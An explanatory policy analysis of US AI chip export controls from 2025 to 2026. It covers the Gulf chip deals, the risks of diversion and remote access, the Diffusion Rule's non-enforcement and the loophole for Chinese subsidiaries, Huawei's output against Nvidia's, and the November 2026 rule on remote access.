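The answer depends on whether the US was short of chips or of places to run them. Chips were scarce by July 2026. Chris McGuire, who led the White House's chip export policy under Biden, said that more sales to the UAE would worsen an already severe shortage, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The shortage supports Schneider's argument about where data centres would be built. His argument about who would use them is weaker, because American companies were supposed to get four-fifths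 of the UAE's chips.

If Washington did want to sell, Schneider thought it could ask for much more. He suggested charging three times the market price and using some of the money to triple BIS's budget, or demanding that the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese technology companies. At the least, he wanted American hyperscalers to hold an off-switch. He distrusted G42 in particular because of its ties to China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* confirms that G42 once held stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

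Schneider gave the US government a 15% chance, "generously", of resolving the security problems Patel had raised and resisting pushback from industry and politicians. He didn't explain how he got the number. It was mainly a judgement about politics, since he doubted that an official who found diverted chips could stop shipments after a Gulf ruler called Trump. He and Patel also argued about the deals on the podcast, where Schneider said he was trying to "keep the GPUs in actual democracies".

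### Counting server racks

Sacks said diversion was easy to prevent because an AI supercomputer is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an auditor could visit the data centre and count the racks. Mowshowitz found it terrifying that people were defending this argument. He put it to OpenAI's o3 model, and according to its response, someone could slide the chips out in minutes and leave cheap dummies in their place. The response included a guess that G42 would lose between 5% and 50% of its chips under such a regime, or 1% to 10% of all those in the UAE if the American companies lost none. These estimates have no data behind them, so they shouldn't count for much.

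Patel and colleagues thought fears of diversion were overblown but still wanted many more safeguards than Sacks had described. They noted that anyone with physical access to a chip could fake reports from the location software Nvidia had suggested, so they considered unannounced inspections essential. They also wanted constant monitoring, background checks on staff, and identity checks on anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power.

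Schneider doubted that BIS had enough staff for inspections. In a 2022 interview, the former BIS official Kevin Wolf had told him in passing that the Commerce Department had two people doing inspections in China. Schneider said BIS's budget had hardly grown since and that the new administration had made cuts. Wolf was talking about China, however, and one enormous campus full of American companies is easier to inspect than dozens of small sites run by unknown firms. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

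Sacks therefore had a reasonable point about large-scale theft from Abu Dhabi, if inspectors arrived unannounced and looked inside the racks. But he had no answer on remote access, which Mowshowitz considered far more likely. A Chinese company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi without moving them, so a physical inspection would not detect it.

### How much larger than the rule?

Heim calculated that the full five-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced at the time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, count one GB200, which is from the same generation as the B200, as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the campus could hold more than 100 times the Diffusion Rule's country cap of about 50,000 H100 equivalents.

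But that comparison exaggerates the difference because the cap did not apply to validated end users. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the rule could have let many hundreds of thousands of chips into the Gulf.

Construction has also been much slower than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for about January 2028. The table converts the main figures at 2.5 H100s per chip, except for the rule's own limits and Epoch AI's projections.

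| | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: country cap, 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one validated national operator, end of 2025 | about 100,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: the same operator, end of 2026 | about 270,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: the same operator, 2027 | about 320,000 |
| Reported deal: G42's share, per year | about 250,000 |
| Stargate UAE at 200 megawatts, projected for December 2026 | 253,000 |
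| Stargate UAE at one gigawatt, projected for January 2028 | about 2,000,000 |
| Full Abu Dhabi campus, from Heim's estimate | about 6,250,000 |

The first 200 megawatts would have been within the rule's allowance for G42, if BIS had approved the company and it had few other chips in the country. The deals do not go far beyond the rule until about 2028. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set their own threshold for Saudi or Emirati companies at about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years, above which those companies would be on track for data centres at the frontier of AI. G42's reported share would exceed that threshold before the end of the second year.

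### What Washington has approved since

The first large approvals came six months after the announcements. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the latest chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is slightly unclear about whether the two companies had to share that number, but the limit was 35,000 each, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

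That is roughly 87,500 H100 equivalents per company, above the old country cap but below what the rule would have allowed a validated operator by the end of 2025. The actual chip count was about a third of the 100,000 that the research firm TrendForce thought the first 200 megawatts would need. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 chips.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department didn't say what they were. In a memo supporting the sales, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the approvals meet Mowshowitz's condition on security. The Diffusion Rule's requirements, by contrast, were public. By about May 2026 the UAE said it had received a first batch of chips, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online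 Soon*.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) let the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud business Core42 receive AI chips without a licence. It did the same for eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, while other companies in the UAE still needed licences or BIS's approval. BIS mentioned no limit on the number of chips in its explanation of the change. Saudi Arabia got nothing similar. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain and Nvidia announced a more modest plan in October for about 27,000 chips, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

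Officials in the administration had disagreed over licences for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce Department official said there would no longer be room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, Trump's cryptocurrency company. McGuire called the UAE a future "back door for China".

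Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, during the war (Phenomenal World, 2026). This danger had received little attention in the ChinaTalk exchange, although Cowen had wondered how the Gulf states would guard such valuable buildings.

Schneider might have welcomed one condition in the July rule. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their approved status. Becoming US companies would bring them more firmly under US law, but it wouldn't give American hyperscalers the off-switch he had asked for.

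## What happened after enforcement stopped

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the export regulations for eighteen months after BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS made the announcement in a press release, but a US agency can remove a regulation only by publishing another one. BIS had promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and it published neither until November 2026.

BIS once came close to formally rescinding part of the Diffusion Rule. The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed a rule that would rescind "portions" of it and create a "more streamlined framework" for using American AI technology abroad. BIS sent a final version to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

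In *Emergency Pod*, a ChinaTalk episode of 16 June, Schneider (2026) said that when he first heard BIS would not enforce the rule, he assumed a new one would appear a week later. He suspected that the delay arose because officials couldn't agree on a replacement, or feared upsetting the balance that Washington and Beijing had reached in October 2025. His guest McGuire, the former Biden official who was now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), thought the administration had simply neglected the issue.

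### In force but not enforced

In November 2025 Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 withdrawal was itself a rule. This mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure.

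The Commerce Department argued that its press release only began the process of repeal, and that the instruction not to enforce the rule was a matter of internal discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), the Government Accountability Office accepted the first argument, since the department had taken none of the formal steps towards repeal and there was nothing yet to review. It rejected the second because the department had told its staff to ignore the whole rule for every company, with no draft or request for comment, and had thereby suspended duties the rule would have imposed. The non-enforcement policy was therefore itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress.

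The decision changed little in practice. As Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury was more worried for exporters, warning that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. In theory, a later administration could have pursued a company for a sale that BIS had said it would ignore, although the company would have had a good argument that it relied on BIS's word.

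### Selling to Chinese companies abroad

Uncertainty about the rule's status had a more serious effect on sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, a separate provision had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. Without it, Tencent could have used a Malaysian subsidiary to buy chips it couldn't buy in China. The Diffusion Rule removed this provision for the most powerful chips because its own worldwide licence requirement already covered them.

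When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, nothing else in the regulations expressly covered chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries. McGuire told Schneider that companies eventually decided to "take the law literally" and concluded that these subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. People in the industry had told McGuire this was legal.

The Diffusion Rule's text still required a licence for sales to everyone, so "literally" isn't quite the right word. The companies were relying on BIS's May 2025 promise not to enforce that text, which could be read two ways. If BIS was treating the rule as already repealed, the 2023 provision came back and Chinese subsidiaries needed licences. If it was leaving the text in place and ignoring the worldwide requirement, it had no requirement left to enforce against them.

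BIS posted its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) a year later, on Sunday 31 May. It said it had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The license requirement for Chinese companies abroad was older than the rule, so in BIS's view it had applied all along. Two days before the guidance was posted, an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington, as Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters.

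BIS's reading makes sense of the policy, and McGuire agreed that the administration had never meant to allow these sales. But a company could reasonably have read the position differently, and BIS acknowledged receiving questions about it.

Officials continued to disagree after the guidance came out. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), but others in the administration were less sure. In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg report of 5 June, Hawkins described officials arguing for a week about what their own China policy had been for the past year. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, an official said the agency was reviewing its records. Written confirmation would be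 very hard to reconcile with BIS's claim of continuous enforcement.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips. An anonymous person in the supply chain told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, according to Quartz (2026). On the day of the guidance, McGuire wrote that Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale" (Freifeld, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). Two weeks later he told Schneider that he didn't know who had used the loophole or how much. He said the government wouldn't know either, because a seller that thinks it needs no licence doesn't apply for one, so BIS has no applications to count.

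The guidance did nothing about chips that had already arrived. BIS let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing them until further notice, and Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that the agency hadn't defined "bona fide". McGuire added that a middleman in a country such as Malaysia could still have a Chinese company's chip design made at TSMC, a route that BIS narrowed in November.

McGuire blamed the Trump administration for leaving regulations that didn't match its policy in place for a year. That is mostly fair, but his former colleagues helped cause the problem. A week before leaving office, they deleted a separate ban that was over a year old, which left the restriction dependent on a rule their successors might well drop. McGuire called the deletion housekeeping. Keeping both provisions would have been untidy but would have prevented the dispute.

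### McGuire on America's allies

McGuire told Schneider that the collapse of the Diffusion Rule was "very lucky for allies". He found it strange because the administration had tried to extract concessions from allies on most other subjects but gave them everything they wanted on AI chips.

Poland and Portugal, both US allies, would have faced country caps under the rule, while companies from tier one countries would have bought chips much as before. McGuire didn't think tier one's advantage would last, because he expected Washington to ration access to the most capable models, putting the US government and leading American companies ahead of close allies.

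Events that month partly supported his view. Days before the episode, BIS had sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline. McGuire noted that the administration wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting models, yet had now imposed its own restriction. That restriction applied even to Canadians, whose country the rule had placed in tier one.

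### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In January 2025 the industry had warned that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. McGuire estimated China's capacity in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk episode from autumn 2025. Huawei had just published a plan for its AI chips up to 2028, and he compared it with Nvidia's plans by multiplying the power of each company's chips by the number it could make. He assumed that Huawei could link large numbers of weaker chips with no loss of performance, which is generous to Huawei.

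Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had slightly worse specifications than Nvidia's H100 and probably performed a good deal worse in use. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as an H100. McGuire expected the gap to widen, since Huawei seemed to be stuck with an older manufacturing process. Huawei didn't plan to make anything better than the 910C until the end of 2027. Nvidia's chip planned for the third quarter of that year would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's 2027 chip.

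The number of chips Huawei could make was harder to establish. The Commerce Department estimated 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia was making about 5 million that year, and McGuire thought each was five or six times as good as a Huawei chip. On those figures, Nvidia's output had roughly 80 to 150 times the computing power of Huawei's.

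Other analysts thought Huawei could make millions of chips a year, which would narrow the gap with Nvidia but not close it. If Huawei had made two million, Nvidia's output would still have been more than ten times as powerful.

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027 and that Nvidia and Huawei would each make only their best ones, which he admitted was a simplification. Huawei would then need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia. Making them would take 11 million silicon wafers a year, under what he considered generous assumptions about faulty chips and competing demand from smartphones. TSMC's total production was about 17 million.

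McGuire had spent years working on the controls he was defending, but the production figures came from other people, and Schneider said Patel wouldn't dispute the 2026 forecast. McGuire also thought American companies had a reason to exaggerate Huawei's progress. Washington had begun to allow sales to China of chips slightly better than China's best, so the stronger Huawei was, the more Nvidia could sell. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had recently said China was "nanoseconds behind".

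Supplying a few foreign customers would be much easier for Huawei than matching Nvidia, though. If Huawei made 300,000 chips in 2025 and each was as good as an H100, that year's output would have filled the Diffusion Rule's three-year caps for six countries. Schneider asked whether total production was the right measure, and McGuire replied that China would have to meet its own demand before it could export much. He said even 600,000 Ascend chips wouldn't fill Colossus 2, a single data centre that Elon Musk was building.

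His reply is convincing about ordinary commercial sales, but it doesn't rule out Goodrich's earlier worry that Beijing might send a few chips to prominent foreign projects for political reasons. Still, the numbers make it very unlikely that Huawei could have supplied most of tier two, whatever those countries thought of the Diffusion Rule.

They also show why the dispute over subsidiaries mattered. If the Reuters source was right and Chinese companies bought at least 200,000 Blackwell chips abroad, those chips, at 2.5 H100 equivalents each, would have had more computing power than everything Huawei made in 2025.

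### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), an interim final rule that "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. The interim rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a CFR fellow had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

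The repeal removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but it dropped the control on model weights. Countries that had needed licences under the October 2023 update, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, returned to roughly the licensing system set by that update.

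The biggest addition concerns remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The new rule avoids this limit by controlling the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

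BIS set the threshold at a TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100 equivalents. That is well under half of what DeepSeek reportedly used to train V3. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so a Chinese company could apparently rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may still approve large rentals.

BIS also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover much of what ByteDance does with rented chips, although the company also develops AI models. Chips used to recommend videos can usually train models too, so BIS will depend on operators to know what their customers are doing.

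The other main change is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, and Stan describes the reports as monthly. McGuire had argued for something similar in June. He thought China could hardly object to licences for Malaysia or Singapore, because the licences were meant to stop smuggling that was already illegal.

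The table compares the new rule with the tiers.

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where buyers need a licence | Worldwide, with exemptions for tier one and small purchases | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| American companies building in Malaysia | Could use universal status, with at most 7% of their computing power there | Exempt, subject to reporting |
| French or Japanese companies building in Malaysia | Could use universal status, with the same 7% limit | Need a licence |
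| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Restricted only for training the largest models | Needs a licence above about 760 H100 equivalents, except for recommendation systems |
| Model weights | Licence for the largest unpublished models | No control |

The new rule applies to fewer countries but covers renting much more broadly. Poland and Portugal can buy chips freely again, and BIS's summary of the rule mentions no country caps. Malaysia had been one of about 120 countries in tier two and is now one of five that BIS has singled out. Its government may like that even less, though American companies can still build and own as many data centres there as they want.

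Companies from allied countries now face stricter rules than American ones. Under the Diffusion Rule, a French cloud company with universal status could have built in Malaysia on almost the same terms as Microsoft. Now it must apply for a licence that Microsoft doesn't need. In January 2025, Schneider wondered why the hyperscalers weren't supporting a rule that would remove many of their competitors. In these five countries, the replacement favours the hyperscalers more clearly than the Diffusion Rule did.

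The reporting should also give BIS some of the information that Goodrich said it lacked about where chips were supposed to be. BIS will still need enough staff to read the reports and to check who is renting chips from other providers. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes assertions in the new rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".
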